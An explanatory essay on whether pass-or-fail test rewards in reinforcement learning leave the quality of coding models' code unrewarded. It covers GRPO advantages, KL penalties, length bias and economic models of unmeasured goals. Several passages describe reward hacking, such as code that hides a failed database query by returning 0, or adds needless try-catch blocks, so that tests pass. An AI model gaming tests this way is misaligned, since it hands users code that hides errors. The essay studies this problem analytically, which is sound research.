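# Why pass-or-fail test rewards leave code quality unrewarded

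## The argument and the terms it uses

A coding model is a language model that writes and edits computer programs. Developers train many of these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task, a computer runs the attempt against a set of tests, and the training procedure makes passing attempts more likely and failing ones less likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on whether the program passes. Critics of this pass-or-fail test reward argue that it leaves out much of what programmers care about, such as whether a colleague can read the code and change it next year, and that it gradually leads models to write code that works but is otherwise poor. Their argument often combines three claims: that quality earns no reward, that the quality of models' code declines, and that the test reward causes the decline. These claims need different evidence,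 and a person can accept the first while doubting the second.

### One task, two programs

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value, or `None` (Python's marker for "no value") if the list has no such value. One answer is:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    distinct = sorted(set(numbers))
    return distinct[-2] if len(distinct) > 1 else None
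```

Another is:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    a = None
    b = None
    flag = False
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        x = numbers[i]
        if flag == False:
            a = x
            flag = True
        else:
            if x > a:
                b = a
                a = x
            else:
                if x != a:
                    if b is None or x > b:
                        b = x
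    try:
        return b
    except Exception:
        return None
```

The short program removes duplicates, sorts the rest and takes the second-to-last value. A reader can check it in a few seconds. The long one keeps two running values named `a` and `b`, nests its conditions four deep, has an unnecessary flag, and ends with an exception handler that can never run.

Suppose the task comes with five hidden tests, which score the program but which the model never sees. The list `[3, 1, 2]` should give 2, `[5, 5, 4]` should give 4, `[-1, -2]` should give -2, and both `[7]` and the empty list should give `None`. Both programs pass all five, so both earn the full reward, even though the short one is better. Adding tests of the same kind would not change this, because the two functions return the same value for every list of whole numbers.

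### What each stage of training compares the code with

Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's training, and the critics' argument leans on what came before it.

Imitation training comes first. The developer gives the model existing code and worked solutions and adjusts it to predict each next piece of text. Training compares these predictions with a reference text, so variable names, comments and layout count as well as logic. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, describes a current example. Cursor took an existing model, Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining on a mix made up mostly of code, added a short phase of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks, and then began reinforcement learning.

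Preference training replaces the reference text with a judgement. People, or a model in their place, pick the better of two answers. A reward model learns to predict those choices, and the developer trains the main model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. This rewards readable code only if the judges looked at code and took readability into account. For its reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had an earlier model judge each pair of answers four times and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner. The prompts were all non-reasoning questions, and DeepSeek counts coding as reasoning, so this reward model probably learned little about code.

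Reinforcement learning against hidden tests compares a program's behaviour with the behaviour required. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), Chambon, Zheng and colleagues treat the method as settled: the model writes a program, the program runs on hidden test cases, and solutions that pass earn the reward. Tests for tasks in real software projects need more preparation. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team start from a change that a project on the code-hosting site GitHub has already accepted. They separate the fix from the tests that came with it and restore the project to its earlier, broken state. They keep the tests only if they fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. The model must then write its own fix, and the pass-or-fail result is the reward.

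Some developers reward the share of tests passed instead of all or nothing. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) lists this pass rate among the most widely used rewards in the field. The pass rate gives partial credit, but it still depends only on test results. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues recommend execution results as the main reward for writing programs from a description, but acknowledge that a program can behave correctly and still be hard to understand.

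The stages do not always come in this order. DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for R1, and skipped fine-tuning for a sister model, R1-Zero. But the last stage has become more important. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called reinforcement learning from automatically checkable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of training in 2025.

### Cognition's version and its premises

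Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and the code editor Windsurf, stated the argument briefly when it released its SWE-1.5 model in October 2025. In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Teo, Jha and colleagues wrote that if developers use only correctness rewards such as unit tests, "the models aren't incentivized to write high-quality code". They said the result is what people call "AI slop", meaning verbose code with too many try-catch blocks, which intercept errors so that the program can carry on.

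This is a product announcement, and it criticizes other developers' training for a fault that Cognition offers to fix, using rubric graders for code quality in its own training. It reports no comparison between a model trained on tests alone and one trained otherwise. Karpathy has also reported the symptom. In an interview excerpted as *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he complained that models writing code for him were "way too over-defensive" and kept adding try-catch statements he didn't need. That is one programmer's experience on one unusual project, and over-defensive code could have several causes.

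Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The reward in this kind of reinforcement learning depends on test results and on nothing else.
2. Test results carry no information about code quality.
3. Earlier training, by imitation and by preference, did favour good code.
4. Once nothing favours good code, its quality falls.

The argument assumes that the reward depends on tests alone, which is true of some models' training recipes but not others. It is not true of Composer 2, for which Cursor added rewards for coding style, or of SWE-1.5, for which Cognition used graders. The assumption holds without qualification only for test-only training, where test results are the entire reward.

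The claim that test results carry no information about quality is true by construction for the two programs above. It might not hold across thousands of tasks, because a test reward would indirectly favour clarity if tangled programs failed more often than clear ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve models' code, cites one measurement on tasks in the programming language C#, where the correlation between correctness and structural quality was 0.075, close to none. This supports the critics, though it covers only one language.

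Whether earlier training favoured good code depends on the data. Imitation teaches the model the habits of whatever code the developer collected, good or bad, and preference training teaches it the raters' tastes. The weakest step in the argument as it stands is from "nothing favours good code" to "quality falls". Ceasing to favour good code does not by itself favour bad code, so for quality to fall, something else has to move the model's code away from the habits it learned by imitation.

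### Unrewarded, penalised, declining

A property of code is unrewarded if changing it does not affect the expected reward. It is penalised if better versions receive less reward on average. It is declining if the model's code gets worse in that property relative to the reference model's code on the same tasks. The reference model is the model before reinforcement learning began. "Quality drift" means such a decline. A property can be unrewarded throughout training without declining.

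Execution speed is a useful comparison because a computer can measure it. Chambon's group cite a benchmark of performance work in real code repositories, on which Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced correct patches 81% of the time but captured only 4.1% of the speedup that experts achieved. They then added speed to the reward for CWM, a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Under the standard correctness reward, 13.7% of its attempts were both correct and as fast as the quickest 30% of human submissions. With speed in the reward, the figure was 30.9%, and the score for correctness alone held steady. Speed was low in both cases and improved when it was rewarded, but neither result shows that test rewards had made the code slower.

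Penalties are harder to spot. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on correctness and a simple format rule, and the model's written reasoning was hard to read, sometimes mixing English and Chinese. When the company added a reward for staying in one language, performance fell slightly. There seems to have been a mild trade-off between readability and correctness in the reasoning text, but it may not have applied to the code the model wrote.

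Cursor observed that Composer 2 began to leave long chains of reasoning in its code comments during reinforcement learning, and mentions this as an example of the behaviour that leads it to add further rewards. This is consistent with the critics' argument, since a rambling comment does not make a unit test fail. However, it does not show that pass-or-fail rewards were the cause, because Composer 2's reward also included style terms and a length penalty. Cursor also does not report how often the problem occurred.

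### What counts as code quality, and how people measure it

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010, whose 2023 text appears in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), divides the quality of a software product into nine characteristics. Hidden tests bear mostly on one of them, functional suitability, which is whether the product does what its users need. The other eight are maintainability, reliability, security, safety, flexibility, compatibility with other products, performance efficiency, and interaction capability (usability, in the previous edition). The critics' complaint is mostly about maintainability, which the standard defines as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify the product. It has five parts:

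- modularity, so that a change to one component does not disturb the others;
- reusability in other systems;
- analysability, the ease of finding a fault or judging what a change will affect;
- modifiability without introducing defects;
- testability.

The standard has no entry for readability, and the closest it comes is analysability. In this argument, code quality covers readability, modularity, maintainability and robustness to conditions outside the tests. The standard also counts speed and security as quality, but a developer can often check those by running the program. Maintainability depends on the people who will maintain the code, so every measure of it is a proxy.

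Static analysers such as Pylint inspect code without running it and count likely defects and style violations. On the long program above, Pylint would report `flag == False` and the catch-all exception handler, but not the larger fault, which is that a three-line solution exists. In Kadam's own experiments, when a model revised its code in response to an analyser's warnings, the number of warnings fell, but a language-model judge rated the revised code lower for every model he tried.

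Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. If each branch, loop, exception handler and `or` adds one, the short program scores 2 and the long one 8, which matches how complex they would feel to a reader. The measure ignores names and comments, and much of it reflects length. In a dataset Kadam cites of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions, complexity measures carried little information once the researchers controlled for size. A newer, related measure that gives extra weight to nesting does somewhat better. Across about 24,000 ratings of 427 snippets, it correlated with how long people took to understand code and how clear they found it, but results were mixed on whether they understood it correctly.

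Rubric graders are language models that score code against written criteria. They can take in things that no count reaches, such as whether a name describes what the variable holds or whether the approach suits the task. Their scores are also unsteady. Kadam cites a study in which every judge model changed its scores after superficial edits such as renamed variables or added comments. On another benchmark, model ratings of readability had a correlation with human ratings of 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, and for Java an older statistical formula did better, at 0.31. (Kadam is the review's sole author and used language models to screen and extract the studies, though he reports checking each quoted figure against its source.)

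Human reviewers remain the standard for judging code quality. They know the project's conventions and notice when code is not ready for production even though every metric looks fine, but they are slow and expensive. The Qwen Team describes a similar trade-off: expert review is faithful to what the user wanted and hard to game, but it cannot scale to training; model judges scale, but a stronger model learns to exploit them; and unit tests scale well but "cover only a thin layer of intent".

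### Robustness is a mixed case

The standard also has no heading for robustness, meaning sensible behaviour under conditions nobody tested. Robustness falls partly under faultlessness, which concerns normal operation, and partly under fault tolerance, which concerns operation despite hardware or software faults.

Tests do reward some robustness. The five tests for the second-largest number include an empty list, so a program that crashed on empty lists would get no reward, and training would push the model toward handling them. None of the five includes a list with a missing entry, such as `[3, None, 2]`. Both programs stop with an error on that input, and a program that handled it would get no more reward than they do. How much robustness goes unrewarded therefore depends on how thorough the tests are, and ordinary test sets can be thin. EvalPlus, a project that expanded the tests of the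 HumanEval coding benchmark 80-fold, cut models' measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%, according to Kadam. The programs that caused the drop had passed the original tests but failed on inputs those tests left out. The Qwen Team point out that when a wrong program passes during training, the reward reinforces the mistake.

Test rewards sometimes favour the worse program. *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a function that queries a database for a number and, if the query fails for any reason, logs a warning and returns 0. Hiding the failure makes the function more likely to pass an integration test, which runs several parts of a system together. But code that calls the function cannot distinguish a real 0 from a lost connection, and if the number is the price of an item in a shop, the mistake could be costly. A version that reported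 the error would be better, yet the reward penalises it. A test that cut the connection and required an error message would reverse the ranking, but somebody has to think of writing it. The post is one programmer's illustration and gives no count of how often this happens in training.

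## What the reward formula implies

Part of the critics' argument can be checked mathematically, because a pass-or-fail reward has only two values and the training algorithms that use it are short formulas. When nothing favours good code, quality falls under some conditions, while under others training leaves the style of a model's passing programs unchanged.

### Every passing program gets the same advantage

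A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath* and DeepSeek later used for R1. For each task the model writes a group of answers, and the procedure compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the whole group. The result is the answer's advantage:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
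```

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and the further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the effect.

Suppose the model writes eight programs for the second-largest-number task and four of them pass. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each passing program gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each failing program gets −1. If the three-line version and the version with the useless flag and nested conditions both pass, both get +1. GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or a fragment of one) in an answer (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*), so the exception handler that can never run gets the same +1 as the comparison that finds the answer.

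The general case appears in Mroueh (2025), *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. If a share p of the answers passes, each passing answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failing answer has −√(p/(1 − p)). For groups of eight this gives:

| Programs that pass | Advantage if passing | Advantage if failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
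| 8 of 8 | 0 | (none fail) |

The advantage is large in magnitude for both rare successes and rare failures. The exact figures depend on implementation details, such as the convention for computing the standard deviation, which *OR Else* (2026) mentions. Dividing by seven instead of eight would turn the ±1 into ±0.94. Under either convention, the advantage depends only on which programs passed.

When all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) counts this as a limitation of GRPO, since tasks that are too easy or too hard produce no learning signal. A task the model always solves therefore doesn't push it toward better or worse code, even though easy tasks would leave the most room to work on style.

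Results vary between groups, but the same formula gives the average over many groups. When groups are large, programs written in a particular style have an average advantage proportional to that style's pass rate minus the model's overall pass rate. Clean code therefore has an average advantage of zero if it passes as often as messy code, and a negative one if it passes less often. In the second case, the reward penalises clean code in the sense defined earlier, even though the tests don't check style.

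### Where training ends up under a KL penalty

Advantages describe single updates. To find where training leads, one has to look at the whole objective, which in many recipes is the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

```
expected reward − β × KL(model, reference model)
```

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for an answer and the reference model's, averaged over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gave. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

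Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show which distribution maximises this objective. For a task x and a program y, it is:

```
π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)
```

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model answers task x with program y, r(x,y) is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the objective gives a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the distribution in the formula. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the model matches the formula.

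With a reward of 0 or 1, the exponential is exp(1/β) for every program that passes and 1 for every program that fails. Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the probability of every passing program for a given task by the same factor. If the reference model writes one passing program three times as often as another, the optimal model does too, whatever the value of β.

Mroueh derives the same structure for repeated rounds of GRPO. The factors depend on the success rate in the previous round, but each round still reweights the reference model by pass or fail alone. His proof covers a simplified version of GRPO without clipping (a cap on the size of each update).

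GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) state in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if two samples have the same reward, training leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the reference model. They regard this as a defect, since a researcher who wants varied solutions would like the rare correct ones to become more common, and lowering β does not help. The result is also awkward for critics of test rewards, because it implies that a reward that ignores style makes passing programs neither cleaner nor messier at this optimum.

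### A worked example

The optimum removes failing programs, which may differ in style from passing ones, so the overall share of clean programs can change. Suppose 40% of the reference model's programs for a task are clean and 60% are messy. The table shows the share of clean programs among all those the model writes for that task, at the optimum for different values of β.

| | Clean passes 40%, messy 60% | Both pass 50% | Clean passes 60%, messy 40% |
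|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| β = 1 | 36% | 40% | 45% |
| β = 0.5 | 33% | 40% | 48% |
| β = 0.1 | 31% | 40% | 50% |

The last row is easy to check by hand. At β = 0.1, the value Mroueh used in his experiment, the formula multiplies each passing program's weight by about 22,000, so failing programs almost disappear and the result is close to the reference model's output with the failures removed. In the first column, clean programs that pass make up 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the reference model's output, and messy programs that pass make up 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The clean share of passing programs is therefore 16/52, or 31%. In the last column, both products are 24%, so the split is even.

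Test-only training can therefore lower code quality without rewarding bad code, provided that messy code passes more often than clean code. But even with β close to zero, the model's code is no messier than the passing programs the reference model already wrote. For the share of clean code to fall from 40% to 10%, messy code would have to pass six times as often as clean code.

The direction of the effect on style depends on the correlation between style and passing among one model's attempts at one task. The near-zero correlation for C# mentioned earlier suggests a small effect, if it also holds among such attempts. Kadam also reports that maintainability rose with capability across thirteen current models, but this compares different models, not attempts by the same model. A newer model could write cleaner and more correct code than an older one even if its own clean attempts passed no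 more often than its messy ones.

Comparing passing programs before and after training can mislead in a similar way. The formula keeps the mix of styles constant within each task. If the trained model solves more of the hard tasks, and solutions to hard tasks tend to be longer and more tangled, the average passing program will look worse even if the mix has not changed on any single task. The definition of quality drift therefore requires the same tasks, and a careful comparison would also check the mix of passing programs task by task.

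### What the optimum leaves out

The derivation assumes that a model can adjust each program's probability separately. A real model uses the same weights for all tasks, so an update on one task also changes its behaviour on others. If the passing solutions to some hard tasks happen to contain many defensive checks, the model may also start adding them to solutions where they do nothing.

The formula also assumes that β is above zero. If a developer drops the penalty, as some do, the formula no longer applies. The objective is then the expected reward, and Korbak and colleagues point out that the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. When thousands of programs pass, the objective does not determine how to divide the probability among them, so a model that wrote only clean passing programs would score the same as one that wrote only messy passing ones.

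Liu's group leave out the penalty. They argue that preference training needs it because a reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, so the trained model has to stay close to the reference model. A rule-based check does not have that weakness. This is a sensible argument about whether the reward measures correctness, but the penalty also keeps the model's style close to the reference model's, and no other term in the objective does that. Without the penalty, the finished model's style depends on the path training happened to take.

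Stopping training early can partly replace the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes stopping at a chosen KL distance as an implicit form of the same regularisation, and mentions evidence that explicit penalties often add little beyond it. It also warns that mathematical results about the limit of training only suggest what happens in practice.

### Common answers tend to gain on rare ones

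Real training reinforces only the programs that the model happened to write. A program with a 10% probability has a 57% chance of appearing at least once in eight attempts, while one with a 1% probability has an 8% chance. Even if both are correct, the more common one gets rewarded far more often.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove this for a procedure that draws answers from the starting model, then gives a reward of 1 to the correct answers it has seen and 0 to everything else, including correct answers it never drew. They show that the more probable a correct answer was at the start, the more likely training is to increase its probability. If the procedure could reward every correct answer, each would gain in proportion to its starting probability. Gai and colleagues call that a bias too, because common answers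 get larger boosts. But the mix of styles would stay the same, as in the KL formula, because proportional gains keep the ratios between correct answers fixed. If one answer goes from 10% to 20% and another from 1% to 2%, the first is still ten times as probable as the second.

The route can change the mix even without sampling noise. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, treat each possible outcome as a separate option and let training follow the gradient of the expected reward. For two outcomes i and j, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities changes at this rate:

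```
p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j
```

Each p is an outcome's current probability, and each a is its advantage, here the reward minus the average reward. Two passing outcomes have equal advantages, so the more probable one becomes even more likely relative to the other, and at an increasing rate.

The effect can be large. A simplified version of the 40/60 example has three outcomes: a clean pass, a messy pass and a failure. If half the programs in each style pass at the start, the equations show the clean share of passing programs falling from 40% to 31% by the time 90% of all programs pass, and to 17% by the time 99% do. Messy code never had a better pass rate, but it gained because it was more common at the start. If the starting shares had been 60% clean and 40% messy, clean code would have gained by the same amount.

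This is the closest mathematical support for the critics' claim that quality falls because nothing rewards it, but I would not rely on those percentages, and critics shouldn't either.

Treating all clean programs as one outcome and all messy programs as another is a simplification, because the feedback works on individual programs. There may be only a few clean ways to write a function that finds the second-largest number, and thousands of messy ones. The model's single most probable program could then be clean even if most of the programs it writes are messy, and in that case the feedback would favour clean code.

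A KL penalty counters this feedback by pulling the model back toward the reference mix, although Sinha and colleagues argue that it needs careful tuning to prevent collapse. They tested the theory on a grid with four equally rewarding regions, where GRPO put most of its probability on one. Their other tests used reasoning puzzles and molecule design. Gai's group used arithmetic puzzles and mathematics, and neither group measured code style.

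The loss of variety itself has better support. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that during training with automatically checkable rewards, a model's single attempts often become more accurate while the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds goes down. This would be expected if the attempts had become more alike. Korbak and colleagues list code generation among the tasks where researchers had seen reward maximisation make a model's output less fluent and diverse. Less variety does not necessarily mean lower quality, since a model that settled on one clean idiom for each problem would also have lost variety.

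### GRPO's length bias

GRPO's original formula also affects style because it divides each answer's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the answer. If a passing answer has an advantage of +1, each token gets a weight of 0.02 in a 50-token answer but only 0.005 in a 200-token answer, so the update reinforces each token of the shorter answer more strongly. If a failing answer has an advantage of −1, the weights are −0.02 and −0.005, so the update penalizes each token of the longer answer less.

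Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours shorter answers among correct ones and longer answers among incorrect ones. They suggest that this bias explains part of the increase in answer length during training, which many researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. They found the same division by length in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm from which GRPO derives, even though the PPO formula does not include it.

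Whether output gets shorter or longer depends on how many incorrect answers the model learns from. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that training only on correct answers would favour shorter output, while training only on incorrect answers would favour longer output. *RL in Name Only* (2025) found that a model trained on both kinds of answer wrote more than one trained only on correct answers.

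For code, the bias favors shorter passing answers, contrary to the usual complaint about verbosity. If both versions of the second-largest-number function pass, the three-line one is reinforced more per token. But shorter code isn't reliably better, since deleting comments and shortening names to single letters also saves tokens. Furthermore, GRPO counts the length of the whole answer, which for a reasoning model may be mostly reasoning text. Kadam knows of no study that has directly measured whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

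The bias is also easy to remove. Liu's group proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, because that gives extra weight to questions that nearly all or nearly none of the answers get right. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes another variant, DAPO, which gives every token equal weight across all the answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends Dr. GRPO as a small code change when a model's answers keep getting longer but not more accurate. A developer can therefore fix verbosity from this source by changing the formula, without adding any measure of quality to the reward.

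### Two general models of unmeasured goals

Economists studied rewards that cover only part of what matters long before coding models existed. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure the results of only some of them. If effort on one task makes another harder, paying for measured results draws effort away from the unmeasured tasks. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. But if effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, paying for measured results improves both.

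Their most extreme case assumes that the unmeasured task is essential and that the worker would willingly put some effort into both tasks for a flat wage. The best contract then has no performance pay. The reference model is roughly like the flat-wage worker, because it writes clean code some of the time without any reward for it.

A coding model has no effort to save, so the comparison needs another scarce resource, which could be the limited number of tokens the model may use for a task. Tidying code after the tests pass uses tokens that the model could have used to get a harder part right. For small functions there may be no conflict, since the clean version of the second-largest-number function takes fewer tokens than the messy one. In a long task where the model keeps editing its own files, clear code might even help it pass the tests, which would make quality and correctness complements.

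Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) make stronger assumptions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and reach a harsher conclusion. In their model, a person values many attributes of the world, and a machine maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so past a certain point the machine can increase one only by reducing another. If the machine keeps optimising, it drives the attributes missing from the proxy to their lowest possible levels. Under some further conditions, the person ends up worse off than if the machine had done nothing.

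This model only partly fits code. Its proxy keeps rising as the machine gets more of what the proxy measures, so the machine can always gain by sacrificing what the proxy leaves out. A pass-or-fail reward stops at 1, so once a program passes reliably, making it less readable adds no reward. The model fits better on hard tasks, where the program often fails and anything that raises the pass rate raises the average reward. It also fits better when the worse program is more likely to pass, as with the database function that returns 0 when its query fails.

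The conclusions of both models depend on whether correctness and quality compete, and for code the evidence is mixed. Masud and colleagues list correctness, security, efficiency and readability as competing goals. Kadam tested ten techniques for improving code. On HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with extra tests, almost every technique lowered correctness for the two language models that had been most accurate without them. The largest loss was 9.94 percentage points. But on programming contests held after the models' training data ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. Kadam concludes that much of the loss is specific to HumanEval+, whose problems have probably leaked into training data. Some of the apparent conflict between quality and correctness may therefore arise because the techniques disturb solutions that the models had memorised.

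## Forces that preserve code quality or wear it down

A test reward that ignores style can still leave a model's style intact if something else in the training preserves it. The KL penalty is the obvious candidate. Other candidates include the way reinforcement learning draws its training data from the model itself, and the trouble that messy code can cause an agent that has to extend it. Some habits work against these forces because they make code worse but more likely to pass the tests.

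### The KL penalty is often weak or missing

In theory, even a small KL penalty preserves the reference model's mix of clean and messy programs among those that pass. But the penalty competes with the reward, and its coefficient β sets how much extra reward it takes to buy a change of style. Suppose the reference model wraps 40% of its programs for some task in a catch-all exception handler. A model that always did so would have a KL divergence of ln(1/0.4), or 0.92, from the reference model. The table shows how far the habit would have to raise the overall pass rate before always adding the handler beat keeping the old mix. (A smaller rise could still justify a partial shift.)

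| β | Penalty for always adding the handler | Rise in pass rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.037 | 3.7 points |
| 0.02 | 0.018 | 1.8 points |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.09 points |
| 0 | 0 | any rise |

All four values appear in published recipes. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04, from *DeepSeekMath*, as an example of a common setting. *SWE-growth* (2026), a recipe for software-engineering agents, uses 0.02. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) uses 0.001 for training on code tests. *Euston* (2026) also uses 0.001, for a mathematics model, and describes it as a low value that leaves the model substantial freedom to move.

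Several recipes have no KL penalty, often for reasons that have little to do with style. *SWE-Master* (2026), another recipe for software-engineering agents, removes it, as does *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), which cites recent practice. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disables it so that only the reward shapes the model. For *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a science and mathematics model, the developers dropped it because the trained and reference models did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs. Cursor, however, kept a KL term for its commercial model, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

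Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a more substantive reason in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*. They trained small Qwen models on programming problems with a reward of 0 or 1, and found that runs with the standard penalty had less varied answers and early gains that later reversed. This is surprising because, in theory, the penalty protects variety. However, their comparison removed the penalty and loosened the clipping at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

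Researchers also disagree about whether the penalty preserves earlier behaviour when developers do keep it. *APO* (2025) studied models that handle both images and text. The model without the penalty learned its reasoning tasks faster but later began to decline, while the model with the penalty did consistently better on general benchmarks. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared a penalty of β = 0.05 with no penalty on language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Both settings gave much the same balance between learning the new task and losing accuracy on others, except when the researchers trained Llama models to follow instructions.

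Even with a penalty, training may not reach the optimum that the formula describes. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a real network usually can't represent that optimum exactly, and that a small β then pushes it to concentrate on a few passing outputs. He demonstrates this with a toy model. The result also depends on how the penalty is implemented. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that one way of adding it gives biased gradients, and that a 7-billion-parameter model trained that way did worse than models trained with unbiased versions. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) regularly replaces the reference model with the current one, which limits how fast the model changes but not how far it eventually moves from its starting point.

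### Training on the model's own programs

The penalty made little difference in most of the experiments by Chen and colleagues. They conclude that the model's earlier abilities were protected by on-policy data, meaning answers that the model being trained has just written itself. Fine-tuning on someone else's solutions, by contrast, can pull the model toward programs it would hardly ever have written.

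Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give the best-known statement of this idea in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, with a pass-or-fail reward and no explicit KL penalty, and compared the results with fine-tuning on the same prompts. As the reinforcement-learning runs got better at the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, while the fine-tuned models' scores fell a lot. Forgetting rose with a model's KL divergence from the starting model on the new task, and a curve fitted to that divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

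Their second experiment is closer to the case of many programs that all pass. A small network had to label pictures of handwritten digits, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. With reinforcement learning, the network could use any of the correct labels, and it forgot less of an earlier task than a network fine-tuned on an arbitrary set of them. The researchers then identified the correct labels closest to what the network already tended to output, and fine-tuning on those preserved even more of the earlier task than reinforcement learning did. So reinforcement learning seems to reduce forgetting only by keeping the training answers close to what the model already does.

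The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, training on a pass-or-fail reward converges to the always-passing model closest to the starting model, even without a KL penalty. For code, this would mean that style survives except for whatever is lost when failing programs are removed. This seems to conflict with the result from Sinha's group, in which common answers become more likely relative to equally good rare ones. The two results idealise training differently. Shenfeld and colleagues treat it as repeated rounds of discarding the failures and fitting the model to what remains, which preserves the relative frequencies of the passing programs. Sinha's equations describe small gradient steps, which don't preserve them. Developers train with gradient steps, so the theorem probably overstates how much of the original style survives.

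Later work supports parts of this picture and disputes others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a similar contrast, in which reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that succeeds and fine-tuning strengthens only the demonstrated ones. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier skills better than fine-tuning even though it moved the model's outputs further in KL divergence, which counts against KL divergence as the explanation. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute the finding that reinforcement learning preserves earlier skills. They trained vision-language models on a sequence of recent tasks, such as navigation and reading financial charts, and the models forgot a good deal under reinforcement learning too. They attribute the milder forgetting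 in earlier studies to the use of very narrow tasks or old benchmarks, which the models may have been trained on already. They also found that a KL penalty computed on the current task did not prevent forgetting on previous ones.

All of these studies measure forgetting as lost accuracy. A model could keep all its skills and still start putting an exception handler in every program. In the example above, that is a shift of only 0.92 for a whole program, regardless of its length. Fine-tuning can also shift a model a long way, so training that shifts it less than fine-tuning may still shift it substantially.

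### Whether clean code is easier to get right

A well-organised program has fewer places to make a mistake. The three-line version of the second-largest-number function removes duplicates first, so later steps don't have to handle them, while the long version handles them inside its nested conditions. If this holds generally, the test reward indirectly favours clean code.

There is little evidence on whether correct code from models also tends to be cleaner, and it is not encouraging. Kadam cites a preprint from Sonar, which sells a static analyser, that found no direct correlation between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing solutions. That finding compares different models, but one of Kadam's own results bears more directly on attempts by the same model. He had models write several programs for each task, then picked one using a ranker that gave weight to analyser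 warnings. For both Gemma models he tested, the chosen programs became less likely to pass the hidden tests as the number of candidates grew. If cleaner attempts were usually the correct ones, picking by cleanliness should have helped.

But analyser warnings are a crude measure of structure, and a single function may be too small for structure to matter. A programmer can work with bad names when there are only ten lines to keep in mind. The argument is more plausible for programs too large to keep in mind all at once.

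### Long tasks and the cost of bad structure

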